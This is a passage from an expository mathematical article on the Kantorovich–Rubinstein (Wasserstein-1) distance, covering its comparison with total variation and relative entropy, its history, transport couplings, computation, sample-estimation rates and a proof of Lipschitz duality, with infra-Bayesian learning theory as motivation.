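# The Kantorovich–Rubinstein distance and Lipschitz duality for comparing beliefs

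## Beliefs as probability distributions, and the choice of a distance

The Kantorovich–Rubinstein (KR) distance measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Each distribution is like a heap of soil spread over the possible outcomes, with the same total weight in both heaps. The distance is the least work needed to turn one heap into the other, where work is the weight moved times how far it moves. Its most common other name is the Wasserstein-1 distance, written W1. Statisticians use it to judge approximations, and computer scientists use it to compare images. It also appears in theoretical research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. There it is used mainly in infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to publish in 2020. An agent's belief about the future is a probability distribution, and a theory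 of learning needs a definition of when two beliefs are close.

*On choosing and bounding probability metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) reviews ten of the many distances between probability distributions, and gives examples in which a sequence of distributions converges under one distance but stays as far as possible from the same limit under another. The case for the KR distance is that it takes into account that some outcomes are closer together than others.

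### Outcomes and beliefs

A metric space is a set X with a distance d(x, y) between any two of its points. The distance is zero only between a point and itself, it is the same in both directions, and going through a third point is never shorter than going directly: d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z). The standard example is the numbers from 0 to 1 with d(x, y) = |x − y|. When the points of X are outcomes, d is called the ground metric, and we have to choose it before we can define a distance between beliefs. The choice is easy for tomorrow's temperature but takes judgement for tomorrow's weather, since one could put sun, rain and snow all at distance 1 from each other or place snow nearer to rain than to sun.

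A metric space is compact if every infinite sequence of points has a subsequence that converges to a point of the space. The interval from 0 to 1, including both endpoints, is compact. The real line isn't, because the sequence 1, 2, 3, … has no convergent subsequence. Kantorovich (1942), in *On the translocation of masses*, assumed a compact space when he set up the transport problem behind the distance. *Proof section to an introduction to credal sets*, an appendix to an infra-Bayesian tutorial, makes the same assumption throughout. Some of the distance's best properties fail without it.

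A probability distribution μ on X gives every event a probability between 0 and 1. The events are the Borel sets of outcomes, which one can build from open sets by taking complements and countable unions. The whole space gets probability 1, and the probabilities of events that don't overlap add up. In this setting, a belief is a probability distribution. The most certain beliefs are point masses, which put all their probability on one outcome. The point mass at 0.9 is written δ₀.₉.

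The expected value of a function f under μ is the average of f(x), weighted by the probabilities μ assigns. For finitely many outcomes it is the sum of μ(x)f(x), and in general it is an integral. A bet that pays 10 on heads and nothing on tails has expected value 5 under a fair coin. Under a point mass at x, the expected value of f is f(x).

We will use two conditions on f, continuity and the stronger Lipschitz condition. A function is continuous if f(xₙ) approaches f(x) whenever xₙ approaches x. For example, x² is continuous, but a payoff that jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold is not. A function is Lipschitz if there is a constant K with |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ K·d(x, y) for all x and y, and 1-Lipschitz if this holds with K = 1. On the interval from 0 to 1, the function 3x is Lipschitz with K = 3. The square root is continuous there but not Lipschitz, because its slope grows without limit near 0.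 If a payoff is Lipschitz with constant K, an error of size ε in the outcome changes the payoff by at most Kε.

### Two distances that leave out the ground metric

Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event, or the supremum of |μ(A) − ν(A)| over events A. If one forecaster puts the chance of rain at 60% and another at 70%, their total variation distance is 0.1. For a finite or countable set of outcomes, it equals half the sum of |μ(x) − ν(x)|. It lies between 0 and 1, though Gibbs and Su warn that some authors use twice this number. *Families of extensions of the Kantorovich-Rubinstein and Lipschitz norms* (Terjék, 2021) uses the doubled convention, so the distance between two different point masses in that paper is 2.

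Relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, comes from information theory. For countably many outcomes it is the sum of μ(x) log(μ(x)/ν(x)). It can be read as the average extra penalty, under a logarithmic scoring rule, for forecasting with ν when outcomes follow μ. If μ is a fair coin and ν is a coin with a 90% chance of heads, the relative entropy is about 0.51 using natural logarithms, but swapping the two gives about 0.37. Relative entropy is therefore not symmetric, and it also violates the triangle inequality, so it is not a metric. If μ gives positive probability to an outcome that ν rules out, the relative entropy is infinite by convention.

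Suppose an agent is certain that some quantity equals 0.9, then revises this to 0.99, then to 0.999, and so on, while the true value is 1. By any ordinary standard, these beliefs are getting better. But the event "the value is exactly 1" has probability 0 under each of them and probability 1 under the point mass at 1, so the total variation distance from each belief to that point mass is 1, the maximum. The relative entropy is also infinite for each belief, in either order, because each distribution puts all its probability on an outcome that has probability 0 under the other. The KR distance is the distance between the two points, since that is the least work needed to move all the probability from one to the other.

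| Belief, compared with certainty of 1 | Total variation | Relative entropy | KR distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty of 0.9 | 1 | infinite | 0.1 |
| Certainty of 0.99 | 1 | infinite | 0.01 |
| Certainty of 0.999 | 1 | infinite | 0.001 |
| Certainty of 0 | 1 | infinite | 1 |

As the last row shows, under total variation an agent who is off by a thousandth is as wrong as one who is off by the full width of the interval.

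This is because d appears in neither formula. Shuffling the outcomes in any way, even moving 0.999 to the far end of the line, would leave both numbers unchanged. The same is true for distributions that aren't point masses. In an example from Gibbs and Su, a distribution gives probability 0.2 to each of the outcomes 0 to 4 and nothing to the outcomes 5 to 9. Relative to the uniform distribution on all ten, its total variation distance is 0.5 and its relative entropy is log 2, about 0.69. Moving the five shares of 0.2 to the even numbers changes neither figure, although the probability now covers the whole range quite evenly. If the ten outcomes are positions on a line, one unit apart, the KR distance from the uniform distribution falls from 2.5 to 0.5, because each surplus of 0.1 now has to move only one unit, to the empty outcome beside it.

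The agent's beliefs do approach the truth in the sense of weak convergence. Distributions μₙ converge weakly to μ if the expected value of f under μₙ approaches its expected value under μ for every bounded continuous function f. For the point masses, this only requires that f(0.9), f(0.99), f(0.999), … approach f(1), which they do because f is continuous. Similarly, the uniform distribution on the n points 1/n, 2/n, …, 1 converges weakly to the uniform distribution on [0, 1] as n grows. The total variation distance between them is nevertheless 1 for every n, because the set of n points has probability 1 under the first distribution and 0 under the second. Gibbs and Su point out that a standardised binomial distribution, such as the rescaled count of heads in n tosses, also stays at total variation distance 1 from its normal limit for every n.

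A sequence of beliefs either converges weakly to a limit or doesn't, but weak convergence doesn't measure how far a given belief is from that limit. On a compact space, the KR distance does, and it shrinks to zero exactly when the sequence converges weakly.

Total variation is still a useful measure. It bounds the disagreement over every event, so it also bounds the error in expected loss for every bounded loss function, including discontinuous ones. For example, a combination lock opens for only one number, so someone who is certain of a neighbouring number is no better off than someone who is certain of a distant one. The KR distance between certainty of the right number and certainty of its neighbour is small, which would be misleading here, at least if the ground metric is the ordinary distance between numbers. The KR distance suits problems in which payoffs vary gradually with the outcome.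 If the ground metric is 1 between any two different outcomes, so that all errors are the same size, the KR distance equals total variation.

### Forecasts that agree for a long time and then part

This kind of closeness is also useful in infra-Bayesianism because its hypotheses are about histories, which are infinite sequences of actions and observations, and two hypotheses may differ only in the distant future. Suppose one forecaster expects fair coin tosses forever, and another expects a billion fair tosses followed by nothing but heads. The first gives probability 0 to the event that every toss after the billionth lands heads, while the second gives it probability 1. Their total variation distance is therefore 1, the same as if they had disagreed from the first toss, and relative entropy is again infinite in both directions. Yet nobody acting on these forecasts could tell them apart during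 the first billion tosses.

A milder disagreement also puts total variation at its maximum. Suppose the tosses are independent under both forecasts, with a chance of heads of 0.5 under the first and 0.501 under the second. By the law of large numbers, the long-run share of heads is 0.5 with probability 1 under the first forecast and 0.501 with probability 1 under the second. The event "the long-run share is 0.5" therefore has probability 1 under the first and 0 under the second, so total variation is at its maximum. The same is true of any fixed error in a coin's bias, however slight, over an infinite sequence of tosses.

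We can fix this by choosing a ground metric under which two histories are close when they first differ late. The KR distance between the two forecasters who agree for a billion tosses is then tiny, because we can match their histories so that no pair differs before the billionth toss.

The choice of distance matters when none of a learner's hypotheses describes the world exactly. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast on AI safety research, Kosoy called this problem non-realizability and attributed it to the real world being more complex than any model the learner could hold. According to Kosoy, virtually all theoretical work on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from reward, had assumed that one of the hypotheses is exactly right. Total variation over infinite histories is small only if the learner's predictions nearly match the world over the entire future at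 once. Weak convergence requires only good predictions up to a horizon that moves further and further out.

If the distance gives little weight to late errors, a hypothesis that predicts well for a billion steps and then fails disastrously counts as very close to the truth. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much the agent cares about the distant future. Economists make the same trade-off when they discount future utility. Even with such a distance, the learner may not have any hypothesis close to the world. Infra-Bayesianism addresses this problem by using sets of distributions as hypotheses, so the distance then has to compare those sets.

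### Who made the distance, and why it has so many names

In 1781 the French mathematician Gaspard Monge asked how to carry soil from excavations to embankments at the least cost. He posed one concrete form of the transport problem but did not define a distance between distributions. Leonid Kantorovich, the Soviet mathematician who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, introduced that distance. Some accounts date it to his 1939 booklet on production planning, but his student Anatoly Vershik, in *Kantorovich metric*, thinks he conceived the problem in the late 1930s and dates its first publication to a 1942 note. That note contains the general transport problem on a compact metric space, its dual problem and a test for whether a transport plan is optimal. Kantorovich didn't learn of Monge's work until the mid-1950s.

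Gennadii Rubinshtein, a pupil of Kantorovich's, added the link to Lipschitz functions. In *L. V. Kantorovich and linear programming*, Vershik (2007) recalls Rubinshtein explaining in the spring of 1957 that the transport cost gives a norm, a notion of size, on differences between distributions, and that the optimality test becomes a statement of duality with Lipschitz functions. His recollection is consistent with the date of Kantorovich and Rubinshtein (1957), *On a functional space and certain extremum problems*, which the journal *Doklady* received on 26 March of that year. A longer paper with the general theory followed in 1958. Some authors cite only the 1957 paper, and others cite only the 1958 one.

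By then others had begun to discover the distance independently, and they continued to do so for decades. The war, the isolation of Soviet mathematics, and censors who distrusted anything that touched on economics had kept the 1942 note little known. Vaserstein (1969), in *Markov Processes over Denumerable Products of Spaces, Describing Large Systems of Automata*, used the distance to study random processes. A year later Roland Dobrushin named it after Vaserstein, and the name stuck in a German spelling, Wasserstein. In ergodic theory, Donald Ornstein developed a version he called the d-bar metric. Fractal researchers call the distance the Hutchinson metric. In computer vision it is called the earth mover's distance, a name that Jorge Stolfi suggested in 1994 and that Rubner, Tomasi and Guibas (2000), in *The Earth Mover's Distance as a Metric for Image Retrieval*, helped make standard.

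Vershik regards the name "Wasserstein" as plainly wrong. *Why the 1-Wasserstein distance is the area between the two marginal CDFs* (2021) reprints a note in which Cédric Villani, who wrote the standard reference on optimal transport, calls the name "very questionable", partly because an explicit definition of the distance is hard to find in Vaserstein's work. Villani's list of discoverers starts with the Italian statistician Corrado Gini, ahead of Kantorovich, so Vershik's claim that Kantorovich had no predecessor but Monge probably holds only for the problem in its general form. The "1" in Wasserstein-1 is the value of p in a family of distances that raise the ground distance to a power p before averaging. Kantorovich and Rubinshtein's duality with Lipschitz functions is for this case.

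## The cost of moving probability

The least work needed to turn one distribution into another depends on which ways of moving probability we allow. Monge allowed only maps, which send all the probability at a point x to a single destination T(x). *Statistical Optimal Transport* (Chewi, Niles-Weed and Rigollet, 2024) gives a small example of why this is too strict. If μ is a point mass at 0 and ν puts half its probability at −1 and half at 1, no map turns μ into ν, because a map can't split the mass at 0. Kantorovich's version of the problem allows mass at one point to be split among several destinations.

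### Couplings

A coupling of μ and ν is a joint distribution γ on pairs (x, y) whose marginals are μ and ν, so γ(A × X) = μ(A) and γ(X × B) = ν(B) for all events A and B. We can read it as a plan that moves probability γ(x, y) from x to y. The amounts leaving x add up to μ(x), and the amounts arriving at y add up to ν(y). We can also read it as a pair of random outcomes, the first distributed as μ and the second as ν, which may be dependent.

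Any two distributions μ and ν have at least one coupling, the independent one, γ(x, y) = μ(x)ν(y). This plan usually moves mass farther than necessary, because it spreads the mass at each point over all the destinations.

The cost of a plan is the expected ground distance between the two outcomes, and the KR distance is the infimum (greatest lower bound) of this cost over all couplings:

W1(μ, ν) = inf over γ of ∫ d(x, y) dγ(x, y).

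Point masses at x and y have only one coupling, so the distance between them is d(x, y), as before.

### Three points on a line

Let the outcomes be 0, 1 and 3, with the ordinary distance between numbers. Let μ = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and ν = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). Compared with ν, μ has 0.3 too much probability at 0 and 0.3 too little at 3. We can turn μ into ν by moving 0.3 directly from 0 to 3, or by moving 0.3 from 0 to 1 and the 0.3 already at 1 to 3.

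| Move | Distance | Straight plan | Two-hop plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0 to 3 | 3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1 to 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1 to 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 3 to 3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total cost | | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The independent coupling has a cost of 1.5. No plan costs less than 0.9, because the mean outcome has to rise from 0.9 to 1.8, and moving an amount of probability p over a distance r raises the mean by at most pr. (The next section generalizes this argument.) The two plans and any mixture of them achieve this minimum, so W1 is 0.9 and the best plan isn't unique. Total variation distance is 0.3, because it measures how much probability has to move but not how far.

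The tie arises because 1 lies on the way from 0 to 3. In general, the triangle inequality for d means that a direct move never costs more than a detour, so we can always leave in place the mass the two distributions share, here (0.2, 0.3, 0.2), and minimize the cost of moving the rest. Giordano (2023), in *On the Use of the Kantorovich-Rubinstein Distance for Dimensionality Reduction*, states this as invariance under mass subtraction. It depends on the cost being a metric. With the squared distances used in the Wasserstein-2 distance, the straight plan costs 0.3 × 9 = 2.7, while the two hops cost 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.5.

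### Why a best plan exists

On a compact space, some plan reaches the infimum, although in general an infimum over infinitely many plans might only be approached. *Monge and Kantorovich problems* (Nenna, 2021) gives a short proof, which goes as follows when the cost is the ground distance.

1. Take a sequence of couplings γ₁, γ₂, … whose costs approach the infimum.
2. The space of pairs X × X is compact too, and on a compact metric space every sequence of probability distributions has a weakly convergent subsequence. Call its limit γ.
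3. The limit is still a coupling. For every continuous f, the expected value of f(x) under each γₙ is its expected value under μ, so the same holds for γ. These expected values determine a distribution, so the first marginal of γ is μ. The second is ν by the same argument.
4. The ground distance is continuous and, on a compact space, bounded. Weak convergence therefore carries the costs to the limit, and the cost of γ is the infimum.

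Compactness is convenient here but not essential. Hur (2024), in *Optimal Transport Theory*, proves the same result for complete separable spaces, such as the real line. In these spaces, any single distribution has nearly all its mass in some compact set.

Monge's problem may have no best map, even when maps from μ to ν exist. In one of Nenna's examples, μ is spread evenly along a vertical segment, and ν is spread evenly over two copies of it, shifted one unit to the left and one unit to the right. The best plan splits the mass at every point in half and moves all of it a distance of 1. A map can get arbitrarily close to this cost by cutting the segment into thin strips and sending alternate strips left and right, each stretched to twice its length. But no map reaches it, because every point would have to move exactly sideways, which would leave gaps in both copies.

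### Why the result is a metric

On a compact space W1 is finite, since no mass moves further than the largest distance in the space. It is symmetric, because reversing a plan does not change its expected distance. The distance from μ to itself is zero, because we can leave all the mass where it is. Conversely, if W1(μ, ν) = 0, then some plan has expected distance zero, because a best plan exists. Under that plan the two outcomes coincide with probability 1, so μ = ν.

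The triangle inequality takes more work. Given a third distribution ρ, we want to show that W1(μ, ν) ≤ W1(μ, ρ) + W1(ρ, ν). Take a best plan α from μ to ρ and a best plan β from ρ to ν. To glue them, we carry out α and then β, and let the mass that arrives at a point z leave again in the same proportions wherever it came from. If β sends a quarter of the mass at z to y, then a quarter of every parcel that arrived at z goes on to y. For finitely many outcomes, this gives a joint distribution on triples:

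Γ(x, z, y) = α(x, z) β(z, y) / ρ(z),

with Γ = 0 where ρ(z) = 0. Summing over y gives back α(x, z), because the amounts β(z, y) add up to ρ(z). Summing over x gives back β(z, y) in the same way. If we sum over z instead, we get a coupling of μ and ν. Its cost is the expected value of d(x, y) under Γ, which is at most the expected value of d(x, z) + d(z, y), and that is W1(μ, ρ) + W1(ρ, ν). The cheapest coupling of μ and ν can't cost more than this one.

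When ρ is continuous, ρ(z) is zero at every point, so dividing by it is undefined. Hur's proof of the gluing lemma uses conditional distributions given z instead.

### Computing the distance

For finitely many outcomes, finding the best plan is a linear program. If μ lives on m points xᵢ and ν on n points yⱼ, the unknowns are the amounts Pᵢⱼ to move from xᵢ to yⱼ:

minimise Σᵢⱼ d(xᵢ, yⱼ) Pᵢⱼ
subject to Pᵢⱼ ≥ 0, Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ = μ(xᵢ) for each i, and Σᵢ Pᵢⱼ = ν(yⱼ) for each j.

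A transport plan has mn unknowns and must satisfy m + n equations, one of which is redundant because both distributions sum to 1. The three-point example has nine unknowns and six equations. A problem with a thousand points on each side has a million unknowns, but some optimal plan uses at most m + n − 1 = 1,999 routes.

The network simplex method exploits this sparsity. It starts from a plan whose routes form a tree linking all the sources and destinations, and it assigns each one a potential. If an unused route costs less than the difference in potential between its ends, the method moves mass onto that route and around the cycle it creates until another route in the cycle is empty. When no such route remains, the plan is optimal. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) rates the method among the most effective exact solvers for medium-sized problems. *An econometrician's guide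 to optimal transport* (2026) finds that network simplex and shortest-path methods are often preferable to extensions of the Hungarian and auction algorithms.

Orlin's algorithm for minimum-cost flows guarantees a running time on the order of n³ log n for n points on each side, so doubling n multiplies the worst-case work by a little more than eight. Memory is also a constraint, since two samples of 100,000 points each give ten billion unknowns. Sinkhorn's algorithm is a popular approximation that adds an entropy term to the objective, which makes each step little more than a matrix-vector multiplication. However, it solves a slightly different problem, and its plans tend to be less sparse, as *A Network Simplex Framework For Discrete Unbalanced Optimal Transport* (2026) points out.

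On a line, we can compute W1 without an optimiser, as the area between two cumulative distribution functions. Let F_μ(t) be the probability that μ gives to outcomes up to t, and define F_ν(t) likewise. Then W1 is ∫ |F_μ(t) − F_ν(t)| dt. Mass moving from x to y crosses every point t in between, so the cost of a plan is the total mass crossing t, in either direction, integrated over t. The net amount that has to cross t is |F_μ(t) − F_ν(t)|, so the cost of every plan is at least the area. The cost equals the area if the plan never sends mass across the same point in both directions. Chewi and colleagues use one such plan, which matches quantiles, the lowest tenth of μ with the lowest tenth of ν and so on.

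In the three-point example, F_μ is 0.5 between 0 and 1 and 0.8 between 1 and 3, while F_ν is 0.2 and 0.5 on the same intervals. The gap is 0.3 over a total length of 3, so the distance is again 0.9. The quantile plan is the two-hop plan. For two samples of equal size, the distance is the average gap between values of equal rank after both samples are sorted.

The crossing argument also works on a tree, where there is only one path between any two points. Removing an edge e cuts the tree in two. If Tₑ is one of the two parts, the net mass that has to cross the edge is |μ(Tₑ) − ν(Tₑ)|, and therefore

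W1(μ, ν) = Σₑ length(e) · |μ(Tₑ) − ν(Tₑ)|.

A plan reaches this bound if it works inward from the leaves, matches as much probability as possible within each branch, and moves only the surplus further.

Suppose that sun, rain and snow are the tips of a three-armed star, with arms of length 3, 1 and 1. Snow is then at distance 2 from rain and 4 from sun. If one forecast gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and another gives 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, multiplying each arm's length by the difference in probability at its tip and adding the results gives 0.2 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.0. The corresponding plan moves 0.2 from sun to snow and 0.1 from rain to snow. The sum can be computed in one pass over the tree, and since histories branch like a tree, the formula will be useful for them too. It fails on graphs with cycles, because there can be more than one route between two points.

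### Estimating the distance from samples

Often we don't know μ and only have n independent samples from it. The natural estimate is the empirical distribution μₙ, which gives each sample probability 1/n. If μ is continuous, the total variation distance between μₙ and μ is 1 however many samples we take. The KR distance between them shrinks to zero as n grows, but very slowly in high dimensions.

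For distributions on the unit cube in d dimensions, Chewi and colleagues show that the expected error from n samples is at most n^(−1/2) for d = 1, (log n / n)^(1/2) for d = 2, and n^(−1/d) for d ≥ 3, up to factors that depend only on d. Halving the error thus takes about four times as many samples in one dimension and about 1,024 times as many in ten. With a million samples, n^(−1/d) is 0.01 for d = 3 but 0.25 for d = 10.

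In high dimensions, the distance between μ and a sample of n points shrinks slowly as n grows, because the points leave much of the space empty. Suppose μ is uniform on the unit cube in d dimensions, and cut the cube into 2n small cubes with sides of length (2n)^(−1/d). At least n of these contain no sample point, so at least half of the probability lies in empty cubes, and most of that has to move a distance comparable to the side. With a million points in ten dimensions, the side is 0.23. The same argument holds for any n points, even if they are spaced as evenly as possible.

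We can see why the change comes at d = 2 by building a plan scale by scale, matching mass within small cubes first and then moving the remaining surpluses between larger ones. There are 2^(dj) cubes with side 2^(−j). The sampling errors in their probabilities add up to about 2^(dj/2)/√n, and correcting them means moving mass about 2^(−j), so the cost at this scale is about 2^((d/2 − 1)j)/√n. In one dimension this falls as the cubes get smaller, so coarse errors dominate and the total is of order 1/√n. In two dimensions all scales contribute equally, which produces the logarithm. Above two dimensions the finest scales dominate, where the cubes have side about n^(−1/d).

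On unbounded spaces, rare distant outcomes can slow convergence further. A theorem of Fournier and Guillin, which *Causal Partial Identification via Conditional Optimal Transport* (2025) restates, adds a term of order n^(−(k−1)/k) when μ has a finite k-th moment. If k is slightly above 1, this term hardly shrinks as n grows.

A more sophisticated estimator doesn't help in general. Chewi and colleagues prove that for d ≥ 3 and any method of estimating μ from n samples, some distribution on the cube gives an expected error of at least (2n)^(−1/d)/16. Estimating only the number W1(μ, ν) is about as hard in the worst case. To do better, we have to assume something about the distributions or use a different distance.

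Samples converge faster when the data have few real degrees of freedom. *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (Weed and Bach, 2017) shows that the rate depends on the intrinsic dimension of μ. Samples from a three-dimensional surface converge at roughly n^(−1/3), even in a hundred-dimensional space. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) still relies on this bound. *Empirical Optimal Transport between Different Measures Adapts to Lower Complexity* (2022) shows that when we compare two different distributions, the simpler one can determine the rate. If one has only finitely many outcomes, the exponent does not get worse as the dimension of the other increases.

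Smoothness also improves the rate. If the density of μ has s square-integrable derivatives, a suitable estimator reaches n^(−(s+1)/(d+2s)). In ten dimensions, five derivatives improve the rate from n^(−0.1) to n^(−0.3), though smooth estimators are harder to compute with. *Estimation of Wasserstein distances in the Spiked Transport Model* (2019) reports a similar trade-off for distributions that differ only within a low-dimensional subspace. Searching for that subspace gives nearly optimal rates, but the paper's results suggest that no computationally efficient method can match them.

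We can get a rate of n^(−1/2) in every dimension by changing the distance. One option is to add Gaussian noise of a fixed width to both distributions before comparing them, although the constant in front of n^(−1/2) then grows exponentially with d. Another is to project both onto random lines and average the one-dimensional distances, which needs only sorting. A third is maximum mean discrepancy, which compares expected values over a much smaller and smoother class of test functions than the 1-Lipschitz ones. *Convergence of Empirical Measures for i.i.d. samples* (2025) obtained the same rate for a family of negative Sobolev norms, again with a constant that depends on d. But the sample looks closer to μ partly because these distances are less sensitive to differences, as Chewi and colleagues remark of maximum mean discrepancy. The slow rate still applies if we need the expected value of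 every 1-Lipschitz payoff to be nearly right.

### Changing the ground metric

The minimum cost depends on the choice of d. If any two distinct outcomes are at distance 1, the cost of a coupling is the probability that its two outcomes differ, and the minimum cost is the total variation distance. For any event A, μ(A) − ν(A) is at most the probability that the first outcome lies in A and the second doesn't, which is at most the probability that they differ, so the cost is at least the total variation distance. A plan that leaves the common mass in place attains this bound, because it moves 1 − Σ min(μ(x), ν(x)), which equals the total variation distance. Giordano proves the equality for continuous distributions too.

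The three-point example changes if we replace the distance between two numbers with its square root. This is also a metric, but under it the cost of a move grows less than proportionally with the move's length.

| Ground metric | Straight plan | Two-hop plan | W1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between numbers | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Square root of that distance | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| 1 between distinct outcomes | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

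In the second and third rows, the two plans no longer tie, because 1 is not on a shortest route from 0 to 3.

On a finite set, the metric can matter only so much. If a is the smallest distance between distinct outcomes and D is the largest, then a·TV ≤ W1 ≤ D·TV, where TV is the total variation distance. The lower bound holds because any plan must move at least TV of the probability over a distance of at least a. The upper bound holds because a plan that leaves the common mass in place moves exactly TV, over a distance of at most D. A sequence of beliefs on a finite set therefore converges under every ground metric or under none, although the choice of metric can still change which of two errors is worse. On an infinite compact space, distinct outcomes can be arbitrarily close together, so a is zero and the lower bound reduces to W1 ≥ 0. This is why the beliefs that closed in on 1 could converge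 in W1 but not in total variation.

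## Lipschitz test functions and the duality theorem

We saw that every plan in the three-point example moves probability an average distance of at least 0.9, because of how far the mean outcome has to rise. The mean is the expected value of the function f(x) = x. The argument uses only the fact that this function changes no faster than distance, so every other 1-Lipschitz function also gives a lower bound. By the duality theorem, the largest of these lower bounds equals the KR distance.

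Write μ(f) for the expected value of f under μ. Then

W1(μ, ν) = sup over 1-Lipschitz f of μ(f) − ν(f).

The right-hand side doesn't involve plans. It needs no absolute value, because −f is 1-Lipschitz whenever f is. Adding a constant to f doesn't change the result, since it shifts both expected values equally. Ok and Weaver (2021), in *Lipschitz Bernoulli Utility Functions*, note that the original theorem assumed a compact space and that later work extended it to every separable metric space (one with a countable dense subset). On unbounded spaces, the expected distance from some fixed point must be finite under both distributions.

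One half of the theorem takes two lines. For any coupling γ and any 1-Lipschitz f,

μ(f) − ν(f) = ∫ (f(x) − f(y)) dγ(x, y)
≤ ∫ d(x, y) dγ(x, y).

The first line holds because γ has marginals μ and ν, and the second because f is 1-Lipschitz. The difference between the integrals of f under μ and ν is therefore at most the transport cost of any plan, so the supremum over f is at most W1. It is harder to prove that the supremum equals W1.

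### Two potentials on a finite space

Suppose first that there are finitely many outcomes, so that the best plan solves a linear program. We can derive the dual program by replacing the constraints on a plan with charges. Let γ(x, y) be any non-negative amounts, whether or not they add up to the right marginals. Charge φ(x) for each unit that should have left x and didn't, and ψ(y) for each unit that should have arrived at y and didn't, with refunds for any excess. The total bill is

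Σ d(x, y)γ(x, y) + Σ φ(x)[μ(x) − Σ_y γ(x, y)] + Σ ψ(y)[ν(y) − Σ_x γ(x, y)],

which we can rearrange as

μ(φ) + ν(ψ) + Σ [d(x, y) − φ(x) − ψ(y)] γ(x, y).

If the planner chooses γ first and an opponent then sets the penalties for mismatched marginals, the planner has to choose a coupling, because the opponent could make the penalty for any mismatch arbitrarily large. The total is then the transport cost of γ, and its minimum is W1.

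Now suppose the opponent goes first. If φ(x) + ψ(y) > d(x, y) for some pair (x, y), the planner can lower the bill without limit by sending ever more mass from x to y. The opponent must therefore keep φ(x) + ψ(y) ≤ d(x, y) everywhere. The planner then does best by moving nothing, and the bill is μ(φ) + ν(ψ).

By the strong duality theorem for linear programs, the order of play makes no difference here, so

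W1(μ, ν) = max of μ(φ) + ν(ψ), subject to φ(x) + ψ(y) ≤ d(x, y) for all x and y.

The functions φ and ψ are, up to sign, the potentials that the network simplex method computes alongside the plan. Thickstun's *Kantorovich-Rubinstein Duality* gives the same derivation on a continuous space, with integrals in place of sums. We start with a finite set because strong duality can fail when there are infinitely many unknowns, so swapping the infimum and supremum on a continuous space needs a separate justification.

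### From two functions to one

For a given φ, the largest ψ that satisfies the constraint is

φ^c(y) = inf over x of d(x, y) − φ(x).

This is the c-transform of φ, where c stands for cost. It has three properties.

1. ψ ≤ φ^c for every ψ that satisfies the constraint, because ψ(y) ≤ d(x, y) − φ(x) for every x.
2. φ^c is 1-Lipschitz. By the triangle inequality, d(x, y) − φ(x) ≤ d(y, y′) + d(x, y′) − φ(x). Taking the infimum over x on both sides gives φ^c(y) ≤ d(y, y′) + φ^c(y′), and we can swap y and y′.
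3. φ ≤ −φ^c. Choosing x = y in the infimum gives φ^c(y) ≤ d(y, y) − φ(y) = −φ(y).

Let f = −φ^c, which is 1-Lipschitz by property 2. Property 3 gives μ(φ) ≤ μ(f), and property 1 gives ν(ψ) ≤ −ν(f). Hence μ(φ) + ν(ψ) ≤ μ(f) − ν(f), so f alone gives a value at least as large as the pair does. If the pair is optimal, μ(f) − ν(f) is at least W1, and by the easy half it can't be more. This proves the theorem for finite sets. The reduction uses the triangle inequality only for property 2.

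For example, let the outcomes be 0, 1 and 3 again, and let all the probability move from 0 to 3. One optimal pair has φ(0) = 0 and ψ(3) = 3, with −10 for all the other values. The −10s are arbitrary because they belong to outcomes with no probability under the relevant distribution. The transform replaces them, giving φ^c(y) = y at all three points, so f(x) = −x. Repeating the transform would change nothing more. Hur proves that with a metric cost, φ^c = −φ whenever φ is 1-Lipschitz.

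### From finite sets to compact spaces

We can cut a compact space into finitely many cells as small as we like, so the general theorem follows from the finite case.

1. Choose ε > 0 and cut X into finitely many disjoint cells, each of diameter at most ε. Pick a point xᵢ in each cell.
2. Let μ′ be the distribution that puts all of each cell's probability under μ on the chosen point, and define ν′ from ν in the same way. We can turn μ into μ′ without moving any mass further than ε, so W1(μ, μ′) ≤ ε, and similarly W1(ν, ν′) ≤ ε.
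3. By the finite case, there is a 1-Lipschitz function f on the chosen points with μ′(f) − ν′(f) = W1(μ′, ν′). Extend it to all of X by letting f(x) be the minimum over i of f(xᵢ) + d(x, xᵢ). By the triangle inequality, the extended function is still 1-Lipschitz and keeps its old values at the chosen points.
4. By the easy half, replacing μ′ with μ and ν′ with ν changes each expected value of f by at most ε. So μ(f) − ν(f) ≥ W1(μ′, ν′) − 2ε.
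5. By the triangle inequality for W1, W1(μ′, ν′) ≥ W1(μ, ν) − 2ε. So μ(f) − ν(f) ≥ W1(μ, ν) − 4ε.

Since ε can be as small as we like, the supremum is at least W1. The proof in *On the Wasserstein distance and the Dobrushin uniqueness theorem* (2023) also divides a compact set into small pieces. Rosendal (2025) uses the same method in *Amenability, Optimal Transport and Abstract Ergodic Theorems* to show that finitely supported distributions come arbitrarily close, in KR distance, to any distribution with finite expected distance from a fixed point.

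Hur's proof starts from the best plan instead of using cells. Suppose this plan moves mass from xᵢ to yᵢ for i = 1, …, n. Reshuffling these destinations can't lower the total distance, or we could improve the plan by rerouting a little mass. Hur fixes one route as a starting point and defines the potential φ(x) as the smallest net change in distance over all chains of reroutings from there to x. A chain that returns to its start can't have a negative net change, so φ is finite along the plan's routes. It satisfies φ(x) + φ^c(y) = d(x, y) on every route, and averaging over the plan gives the theorem. The argument also covers complete separable spaces such as the real line, as long as the expected distances are finite, and shows that some test function reaches the supremum.

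### Why the cost has to be a metric

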